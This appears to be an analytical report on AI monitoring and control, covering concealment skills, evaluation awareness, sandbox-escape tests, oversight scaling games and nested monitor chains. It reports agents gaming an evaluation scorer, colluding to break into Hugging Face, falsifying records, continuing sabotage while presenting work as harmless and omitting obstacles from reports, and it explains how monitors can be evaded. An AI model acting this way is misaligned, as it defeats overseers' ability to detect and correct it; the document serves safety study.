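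Parallel arguments help only as far as they fail independently. Suppose a company starts with a 15% chance that a new model is a schemer and runs three checks, each of which a schemer would pass 30% of the time and a harmless model always. If the checks are independent, a model that passes all three has about a 0.5% chance of being a schemer, which is low enough if the company's limit is 1%. But if a schemer that passes one check always passes the others, because it has recognised that it is being tested, the chance is about 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that they were tests, and thezvi took the similar scores to mean that OpenAI was losing ground.

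## Concealment and coordination skills that may arrive early

Steganography, obfuscation, collusion and reasoning without written text all bear directly on monitoring, and they may not improve in step with a model's other abilities. Anyone who forecasts the gap from general benchmarks assumes that they will. If a model suddenly gets much better at one of these skills, the gap in that skill widens even if the general gap hasn't changed.

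### The four skills

Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. For example, an email that looks harmless to a monitor can contain a message for a recipient who knows what to look for. The recipient could be a person, another model or a later run of the same model.

Obfuscation means making behaviour hard to interpret. A monitor may well notice that a report is vague or incomplete, but it can't determine what the model did or why. Good steganography hides information in output that looks ordinary, so the monitor has no reason to examine it further.

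Collusion means two or more models jointly misleading an overseer. Two agents might cover for each other, or a monitor might stay silent about an agent it has sided with. The models must be willing to help each other, and they must either communicate or guess well what the other will do. They don't need steganography if nobody is reading their messages.

Reasoning without writing out the steps is an ordinary thinking ability, like mental arithmetic. A model can have it without intending to hide anything, but it hinders a monitor just as deliberate concealment would, because the chain of thought no longer contains the steps that led to an action. The monitor can still check the model's actions and outputs, but these reveal much less about the model's intent.

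### Why they could outrun general ability

Abilities develop unevenly. For example, models' control over their written reasoning stayed low for several generations, then rose sharply in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of these skills are also of little use to a monitor. For example, a monitor gains little from being able to think without text, because it has no reasoning to hide and can write out as much as its budget allows. The agent gains much more, so the skill gap would widen even if both models improved equally at this.

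Training can reward such skills without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indicators of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it does write. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Developers do all of these things to make models more capable. OpenAI called both indicators imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

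These findings only partly support early arrival. Text prediction is close to a measure of general ability, so to the extent that better prediction drives reasoning without text, that skill rises along with other abilities rather than ahead of them. But a developer can change the architecture or reinforcement learning between two models of similar overall strength, so two companies with equally capable models could have very different monitoring problems.

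Copies of one model may collude without discussing it, because they share habits and so may reach the same decision. Suppose 700 agents join a forbidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to a person. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is below 0.1%. If they all decide alike, it is 99%. Large human conspiracies tend to leak because people differ, and a company that runs hundreds of copies of one model has less of that protection.

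### UK AISI's December 2026 results

Taylor and colleagues found in December that models are becoming harder to monitor, based on UK AISI's pre-release tests. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight*. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 gives the main figures.

#### Reasoning without text

The largest change is GPT-6 Astra's jump in mathematics without written working, from problems estimated to take a strong student about 6 minutes to problems estimated to take about 40. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days for software tasks, a rise of that size would take about a year.

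A separate estimate, which covers more than mathematics, agrees fairly well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tasks. It improved most clearly on tasks that, like planning, require sequential steps, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups.

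Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the same team had earlier made a median prediction that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that level in 2026. This is the best evidence that one of the four skills has arrived early, because the forecast was for this particular skill and used recent data. But it shows only that the skill ran ahead of its own trend, and general ability has also beaten several forecasts.

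#### Control over what the model writes

UK AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only explicitly instructed models, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that the study has no figures on how often models omit content this way in actual use.

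OpenAI's figure of 60.9% for Astra comes from much shorter texts, of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one). A model can score well at that length and still fail over a very long text. If it makes one mistake every 5,000 words on average, it will usually get through 1,000 words without one but will almost never get through 50,000.

#### Getting out of a sandbox unnoticed

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach and do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was 32% for DERWENT, the newest model UK AISI tested, and under 15% for earlier models. UK AISI did not name DERWENT's developer.

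The Elo formula turns these rates into differences in skill, if the same monitor judged all the models.

| Model | Executed attempts that succeeded unnoticed | Odds of success | Gain over earlier models, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | under 15% | under 0.18 | |
| DERWENT | 32% | 0.47 | at least 170 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% | 0.82 | at least 266 |

This is a large change for a monitor to handle, but the number combines skill at breaking out with skill at avoiding detection. The other 55% of Mythos 5.2's attempts include any that failed to break out as well as those the monitor caught, so part of the gain may come from getting better at breaking out. Mythos 5.2 is also a stronger model in general, so part of the gain is to be expected. The result shows that the skill gap between these models and an action-only monitor has widened, but it can't show that concealment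 improved faster than other skills.

The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If those runs are included, Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in about 16% of runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, because a scheming model would not refuse to carry out its own plan. But the model chose which runs to refuse, so the ones it attempted may not have been typical. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for ordinary users would be even lower.

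By contrast, the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions, even though it could not read the model's reasoning.

#### Knowing when somebody is watching

In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. A model can consider this without believing it, and in Anthropic's own audits, the thought affected a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 less than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

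Evaluation awareness affects how much researchers can learn about the four skills, although it isn't one of them. One way to check whether it changes a model's behaviour is to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, a set of 500 includes only 20 in which it doesn't.

OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was reading it, which can leave the monitor with less evidence. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the settings that allow the most reasoning, and that Astra became even harder to monitor when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI said that this did not mean Astra routinely deceives users.

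### Hidden messages and misleading reports

The results on steganography are older and much less alarming. *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming* reports that the best models in Google DeepMind's 2025 stealth tests could handle simple one-step cases, such as working a numeric code into an email. They struggled when a task needed several steps of strategy, and Google's newer models had not clearly improved on stealth by February 2026.

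The 2025 results suggest that steganography had not arrived early, but they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. To hide a message, a model has to control its wording closely while appearing to do something else, which is similar to what OpenAI measured when Astra altered its reasoning on request. The 2025 results don't rule out a comparable jump in steganography.

Models can mislead a reader without hidden messages. UK AISI tested whether models continue sabotage already under way, and Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. In some cases, the record also contained reasoning about the sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in these cases, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

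That is roughly a tenfold rise in obfuscation between models released within a few months of each other, although it is based on the small share of runs in which a model continued the sabotage at all. UK AISI could count these cases only because the model's reasoning revealed them. A monitor would have had a good chance of catching them if it read the reasoning, but not if it read only the finished work. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, so the behavior doesn't automatically come with newer models.

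Models can also conceal information without sabotaging anything. According to the passages of OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several companies, including Mythos 5, gave invalid reasons for attacking people outside their task. Neither finding establishes an intention to deceive, but even without one, a monitor has to work out what happened from an account that omits or misstates the important part.

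### The case against early arrival

The strongest reason for doubt is that serious sabotage is usually hard. To corrupt a research programme, for example, a model has to plan over many steps, adapt when something goes wrong and avoid leaving traces. UK AISI's results suggest that models are still bad at hiding this kind of work. They can't reliably keep content out of long reasoning, and monitors catch nearly all of the most complex attempts. UK AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

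Researchers also obtained many of the worrying results by telling models to conceal something, so it is unclear whether models would do so unprompted. OpenAI's agents did try, unprompted, to tamper with the records of their runs and weaken monitoring inside the company, but their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

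Jordan Taylor, lead author of both UK AISI reports, gave a personal view in May 2026 that oversight was "Not great, not terrible". Taylor said people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, either by reading their reasoning or because the models admitted it. Researchers could also usually find hidden goals they had built into a model, provided the model was aware of them. Taylor added that current conditions may be easy compared with what is coming. Even thezvi, who expects chain-of-thought monitoring of OpenAI's models to lose most of its value soon, accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

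These points carry about as much weight as the evidence on the other side, and the two are consistent. Models have become much better at short, simple concealment but remain poor at long, complicated concealment. That is more reassuring if harmful plans take a long time to work out. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without text would still have to write down most of a plan that takes a skilled person a day. Another jump as large as the last one would raise the limit to nearly four and a half hours. UK AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

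The argument from difficulty also gives little protection against a bad monitor, which only has to stay silent.

### Did the Hugging Face agents collude?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. News outlets called it collusion in headlines such as SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and Greenblatt wrote after six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

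OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

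The agents were trying to pass the test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat that would work for every agent. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check they were trying to defeat.

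One agent organised hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but would give the group information. Together they reached several milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. They had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

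Hundreds of models worked together to mislead the automated scorer, which counts as collusion if the scorer is the overseer. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see. The agents coordinated without needing steganography, writing to each other in clipped, jargon-filled English that was hard to follow without context but was not disguised as anything else.

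It is harder to tell whether the attack was scheming. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task and went ahead anyway, and they hid things or tried to. But wherever the investigators saw an agent reason about falsifying records, the aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents also discussed the cheating openly in their chains of thought and made no apparent effort to disguise it there. An agent with a secret long-term aim would have had strong reason to disguise that text first. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about their reasoning being scored, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

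Pursuit of a high score doesn't explain everything either, because an agent that gives up its own chance of passing so that others can pass isn't maximising its score. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. If training for legitimate teamwork produced some of the coordination, that would be a clear case of training unintentionally rewarding a dangerous skill. The investigation didn't cover the origin of the behaviour, and OpenAI redacted part of the description of how it had trained the research model.

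On balance, the evidence suggests that models are pursuing their tasks, with a strong habit of cooperating, rather than scheming in the sense that worries people most. Paul Christiano, formerly head of AI safety at CAISI, drew a similar lesson from that summer's incidents. In Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, he expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks. This is only partly comforting, because such a model can also deceive people who obstruct its task. In UK AISI's July incident, an agent used fake identities to win over a real software maintainer, and when somebody raised the alarm, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

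The incident also suggests that agents share habits. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious. A company that relies on one honest copy to raise the alarm would want a much higher refusal rate, and would need someone monitoring for those alarms.

OpenAI did not monitor its agents closely enough. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the agents' traffic caused an outage that prompted a security investigation, but the company still did not grasp the scale of the problem. OpenAI later admitted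 that early signs could have triggered a faster response, and it promised more computing power for monitoring chains of thought. Such monitoring would probably have caught the agents, since they reasoned openly about cheating. The long delay is therefore poor evidence that models have become exceptionally good at hiding.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out the agents' activity in training since May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators saw only clumsy falsifications and could not rule out skilful ones, which would be harder to find.

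They also had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It was one of the two models that had taken part. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the main problem with its analysis was that it was "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second model's review described the first's concern as possibly overstated, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that the reviewing models were lying, though it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept its own copies' version of events even though there was no general capability gap between it and them.

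## Whether detection keeps up as both models improve

GPT-5.6 Sol was credulous when it reviewed its own copies, which suggests that a company can close the gap in general capability completely and still miss misbehaviour. It might also catch a lot across a wide gap, since some misbehaviour is obvious to anyone who knows what to look for. Forecasting how well monitoring will work therefore requires estimating how fast detection falls as the gap grows, and whether it holds steady when both models improve by the same amount.

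### Four games between weaker and stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having 14 language models play games against each other. In each game, an opponent tries to misbehave and an overseer tries to stop it. Nearly every model played both roles against all the others, and the researchers turned the win rates into two Elo ratings per model, one as overseer and one as opponent. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

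They expected skill at a game to depend on general capability in three stages. A model below some minimum can't really play, so a small improvement in general capability makes no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line. At some higher level the model plays as well as the game allows and its skill levels off, which is why two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. If g is general capability, g₁ the minimum and g₂ the level at which the game is exhausted, then

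- below g₁, skill = s₁
- between g₁ and g₂, skill = s₁ + α(g − g₁)
- above g₂, skill = s₂

The slope α is how many points of skill a model gains per point of general capability. Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, where the models' results showed all three stages, with some scatter among the weakest models. For the oversight games, they used a simpler version, such as a straight line, wherever the data didn't justify the full curve.

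Because of the flat stretches, a more capable trusted model isn't always a better monitor. If a company's trusted model is still below the minimum capability for some kind of checking, a slightly better one will be just as useless. Once the model has reached the upper plateau, a better one will be no more useful, so the company should spend its money on something else.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Opponent's skill as capability rises |
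|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with four other players, which sixth player is secretly eliminating them | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | Rises | Stays level |
| Backdoor Code | Say whether another model has hidden a flaw in a program | Rises slowly | Rises faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a narrated role-play | Rises | Stays roughly level |

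In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did. With slopes like those in Mafia, detection would improve over time if the gap in general capability stayed constant. In Debate and Wargames, the overseer would do better with every upgrade even if the gap widened, because a stronger opponent is barely harder to beat. Only the code game has the pattern people worry about, in which detection gets worse even though the gap stays constant.

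The two games whose results look best for monitoring are also the least like it. Debaters argue against each other, so their skills should stay level however capable they are, whereas a company's monitor usually has no second model arguing the other side. The judges also barely improved on one of the four sets of debate questions. In Wargames, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so a cleverer plan won only if Gemini recognised that it was better. Engels and colleagues changed the rules to try to give stronger opponents an advantage, but this had little effect. They also point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

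The code game is closest to what companies ask of monitors. The opponent had up to five tries at producing a program that passed its ordinary tests but contained a working flaw. If every try failed, it lost before the overseer had read anything. Stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

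So in early 2025, more capable models had an advantage because they were better at writing working code, not because they were better at concealment. Frontier models now write working code much more reliably, so further capability gains probably no longer add to this advantage, and extending the 2025 trend to today's models would be a mistake in either direction. UK AISI's December results suggest that newer models are also better at concealment on short tasks.

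The age of the models limits how well all four results apply to current models. The games took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model of the kind companies now use both as agents and as monitors.

### Chains of monitors

A company can try to cross a large gap in several small steps. Its trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks the next, until the chain reaches the model the company actually wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The chain works only if every check in it works, so with n checks

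P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The formula shows when making each check easier compensates for having more checks. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general capability.

| Number of checks | Task that favours the overseer by 400 points | Task that favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
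| 4 | 52% | 2% |

"Favours the overseer" means that if the two models were equally capable in general, the overseer would still be 400 points ahead at this task. In that case, splitting the gap in two helps a little, but splitting it further doesn't help. When the task favours neither side, every extra step makes things worse, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single check is always best with these slopes. The idea that a company can stay safe by moving in small steps therefore depends on checking being easier than hiding to begin with.

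They then applied the formula to the lines they had fitted to the four games. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of checks, the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further for larger gaps. Even the Debate result is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

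Wargames has the worst figure even though its slopes favour the overseer. Slopes describe how detection changes, but a company also needs detection to be good at the start. If a weak opponent is about as hard to beat as a strong one, a smaller first step doesn't make the first check easier. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for tasks where the overseer starts with an advantage and also has the steeper slope.

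The 14 models' Chatbot Arena scores spanned only 274 points, so no pair had a gap of 400. Nobody tested a chain either, so all four percentages come from extending fitted lines beyond the data.

The formula also assumes that every model in the chain is trying to beat its check. That is right for a worst case, but a company that gives each new model a 15% chance of being a schemer should expect fewer failures. In the two-check example, where each check catches a schemer 76% of the time, at least one schemer gets through 42% of the time if both candidates are schemers, but only about 7% of the time if each has a 15% chance of being one. That is still well above the 1% limit used earlier, and each new chain adds the same risk. After ten chains, the chance that no schemer has got through is below half.

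#### When a link fails

If the first of three checks approves a scheming model, and that model then approves another schemer, the company can end up with three approvals, just as it would if every check had worked. The company can't tell the two cases apart using anything inside the chain, so it can discover the failure only through other evidence, such as human review or an audit by a model outside the chain.

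If the first check in the chain was bad, the company has lost its reason to trust every model above it, whereas a bad last check means withdrawing only one model. Multiplying the checks' success probabilities treats them all alike, but a company with limited human attention should focus most of it on the earliest checks, where the models are also weakest and people can best follow what they do. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real checks may depend on each other, which could make errors either compound or shrink.

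The games also leave out what happens after an overseer wins by noticing that something is wrong. Knowing that the model is bad is useful, but the company can't put that model in charge of the next check. It has to retrain the model or build another one, then show that the new version is sound and hasn't merely learned to pass the checks.

### More thinking and more evidence for a weak monitor

The games give the overseer a fixed amount of effort and a fixed view of its opponent, but companies can change both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, studied the effects of such changes using 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. Some evaluations changed one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's answer. Others used mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes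 to the solution, and tested whether the monitor could recognise which route the model took. A third group used tasks with a known outcome, such as coding tasks that nobody can pass without cheating.

For most of these, the score is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. One that is right on 99% of each kind of case scores 0.98.

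OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports that larger and more capable monitors generally did better at reviewing GPT-5 Thinking. Reasoning monitors also improved when they had more computation, so a company can make up part of a capability gap by paying for the extra computation.

What the monitor could read mattered at least as much. Monitors that saw only the agent's chain of thought did much better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, which did rather poorly. Monitors that saw everything usually did best. When the agent was o4-mini, extra computation also improved the monitor faster if it could read the reasoning, probably because a monitor with only a list of actions soon has little left to analyze. Reading the agent's reasoning can also help a monitor with flaws it wouldn't understand from the code alone.

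The company can also change the agent. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to about 100, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal capability. Replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length often made monitoring much easier, but it slightly lowered capability and required more computation. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model size only once and the medium-sized model was well off the trend. They also left out waiting time, which could matter more than computing costs to a company that needs results quickly.

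A less demanding method is to ask the agent afterwards what it did and let the monitor read the agent's reasoning about the question. This helped most when the agent's original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the agent's replies, which means that the models' reasoning contained admissions that were missing from their replies.

All the monitors came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's agents may have been easier for them to read because the models share habits. The monitors' clearest misses were on tasks where the agent's tools had failed and it claimed to have finished anyway, since a lie that simple takes no reasoning. Small changes in the scores also need careful interpretation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run was statistical noise, and they changed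 their method to screen it out.

#### When reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse

Reading the chain of thought does not always help a monitor. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. By the Elo formula, that is a loss of about 260 points of detection skill, even though neither model changed.

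OpenAI's documentation does not explain the drop or give the number of records, so the drop could be specific to this pair of models or this test. UK AISI pointed to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, so the institute couldn't easily test whether an outside monitor would have done better. A plausible chain of thought can evidently lead a monitor to dismiss a correct suspicion. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports similar research, in which monitoring could become less reliable when the reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong.

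According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), readable reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the monitor is capable enough, does not collude with the agent, and resists biased or self-justifying arguments. A more capable monitor meets the first condition but may still fail the other two.

The agent's reasoning also does not stay equally informative as the agent improves. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through reinforcement learning while keeping the monitor the same. Better performance sometimes coincided with lower monitorability, and reasoning on harder tasks was consistently harder to monitor. This is a problem for forecasts because companies give their strongest models the hardest tasks. However, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used an extra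 stage of training to recover most or all of the monitorability lost in three models whose reasoning text had been deliberately degraded. Financial Express reports that OpenAI, faced with Astra's decline, is looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would depend less on what the model writes.

### When instructions matter more than capability

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) found almost no sign that capability helps detection. The study used nine models as privacy monitors for an imaginary service with many customers. Each monitor read a short exchange and decided whether the reply contained another customer's data. In some exchanges, nobody could have detected a leak, because the wrong customer's details were as plausible as the right ones. In others, the reply was absurd, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

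Xu could calculate how well any monitor could possibly do. Let d measure how different leaks and clean replies look, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Then

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½d,

where accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved. At d = 1, a 20-line program scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Their shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 points, and the correlation with capability was 0.15, far too small to tell apart from chance.

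Xu retested seven models with one added sentence, which told the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind of thing. This raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The sentence made no difference at d = 0, as the formula requires.

For leaks that the exchange alone can't reveal, Xu also varied what the monitors had to compare it with.

| What the monitor had | Accuracy without a rule | Accuracy when told what to compare |
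|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the bottom row, all six models tested made no mistakes when they had both the correct value and the rule. Most of the problem remained when they had only one of the two. The top right figure shows the result of asking the monitors to imagine the second run, which did not help.

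#### What nine models can show

A sample of nine can rule out only a very strong link between capability and detection. By a standard approximation, Xu's data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would have roughly a one in four chance of finding it. Xu acknowledges this limitation, withdraws an earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability, and leaves open whether capability explains the 16-point shortfall that remained after the sentence was added.

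The set-up may also have hidden a link. The monitors had to give their verdicts in at most 40 tokens, which left no room for the written reasoning that helped OpenAI's monitors. Some of the stronger models gave nearly the same verdict every time, whatever they read. The nine monitors, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the ones companies use now.

The experiment does show that capable models can overlook something trivial when nobody tells them to check it. While Xu was building the test, two frontier models approved all 40 of the original topics as sound. A simple statistical check then found that 25 of 28 comparable pairs had a bias that gave the answers away.

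#### What instructions can't cover

Instructions work for the problems their author anticipated. When Xu told monitors to compare one item, they caught 99.7% of the leaks in that item and 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere in the reply. When Xu told them to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. Instructions that work for one problem also may not work for another. On a test for flattery, GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance with the same kind of help that had raised its score to the high nineties on privacy, and GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when given the rule.

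*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) came closer to the problem of a monitor that is too weak. An agent had to reconcile fictional orders and could inflate its completion score without doing the work. The monitor had to distinguish 14 cheating attempts from 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Success on the task itself | Cheating caught | False alarms on honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
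| Llama 3.1 8B, cautious prompt | 2 of 10 | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stricter prompt | 2 of 10 | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cautious prompt | 9 of 10 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the instructions only made the weaker monitor trade missed cheating for false alarms. The more capable monitor was much better at telling cheating from honest mistakes. A model that usually fails a task would plausibly struggle to make that distinction in another model's work, and this looks like the minimum ability in Engels and colleagues' curve. The estimate is rough because it rests on 14 cases of cheating, and Kezendirane notes that the two models differ in more than capability. A program with two fixed rules outperformed both models, catching all 14 cases with one false alarm.

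Then Kezendirane tried a form of cheating that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of the 30 cases, even when the prompt defined cheating by its effect on the score. Llama flagged all 25 cases in the second round, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A model that meets the minimum capability for detecting familiar misbehaviour may therefore still miss unfamiliar kinds.

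### Where relative capability matters

If the record contains no trace of what went wrong, a better monitor won't help, and the company has to collect more evidence by running the task again or keeping the agent's reasoning. If the record does contain a trace and people know what it looks like, a monitor above the minimum ability with clear instructions is usually enough, and sometimes a short program is. The general capability gap can then widen for years without much effect on detecting that kind of misbehaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* offers some support for this from ordinary coding work, where the smaller GPT-5.4-mini held GPT-5.4's rate of misaligned actions to within about two percentage points of a chosen limit.

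Relative capability matters when there is a trace that nobody described in advance, and it matters most when the agent can choose what kind of trace to leave. In Xu's experiment, the leaks were system faults that nobody was trying to hide, and Kezendirane's agent had no instructions to avoid the monitor. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about a scheming model, which would look for whatever the monitor's instructions leave out. The opponents in Mafia and the code game were trying to avoid detection, and there the capability of both sides mattered. A company that uses a weak monitor because it fears scheming is relying on that monitor in the situation where its weakness matters most.

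## How long a control-based safety argument stays valid

A company that can't rule out scheming by its strongest model can still argue that the model is safe to use because its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were scheming. This control-based argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals. But it compares the safeguards with one model's abilities, so it may stop being valid within months if the company adopts a more capable model.

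The argument has four premises:

- Testers can match whatever the model could do to get around the safeguards.
- Monitors catch enough of it.
- People respond before serious harm happens.
- The setting stays as the company described it.

The argument needs all of them. A company that is 95% sure of each premise may be only 80% sure that all four hold.

### Testers who can match the model

The company asks skilled people, usually with AI help, to act as a scheming model and look for ways to cause harm. If they find none, a scheming model no better at this than they are should find none either. This reasoning assumes that the model is no better than the testers, and improving the monitor does not make that assumption true.

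In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that testers start with several advantages over a scheming model. Testers know how the safeguards work, can take their time, and can try again after failing. A real schemer may get only one attempt before somebody catches it. Testers can also think at length, while the models of the time could do little reasoning without writing it down.

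Some of these advantages have shrunk. GPT-6 Astra can reason much further than earlier models without writing anything down. A model is also limited to one attempt only if somebody notices the first. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, so they could try again when something failed.

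A failed search for attacks is also weak evidence that none exist. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't establish an upper limit. Axios reports in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some testers now get far less time to study models before release.

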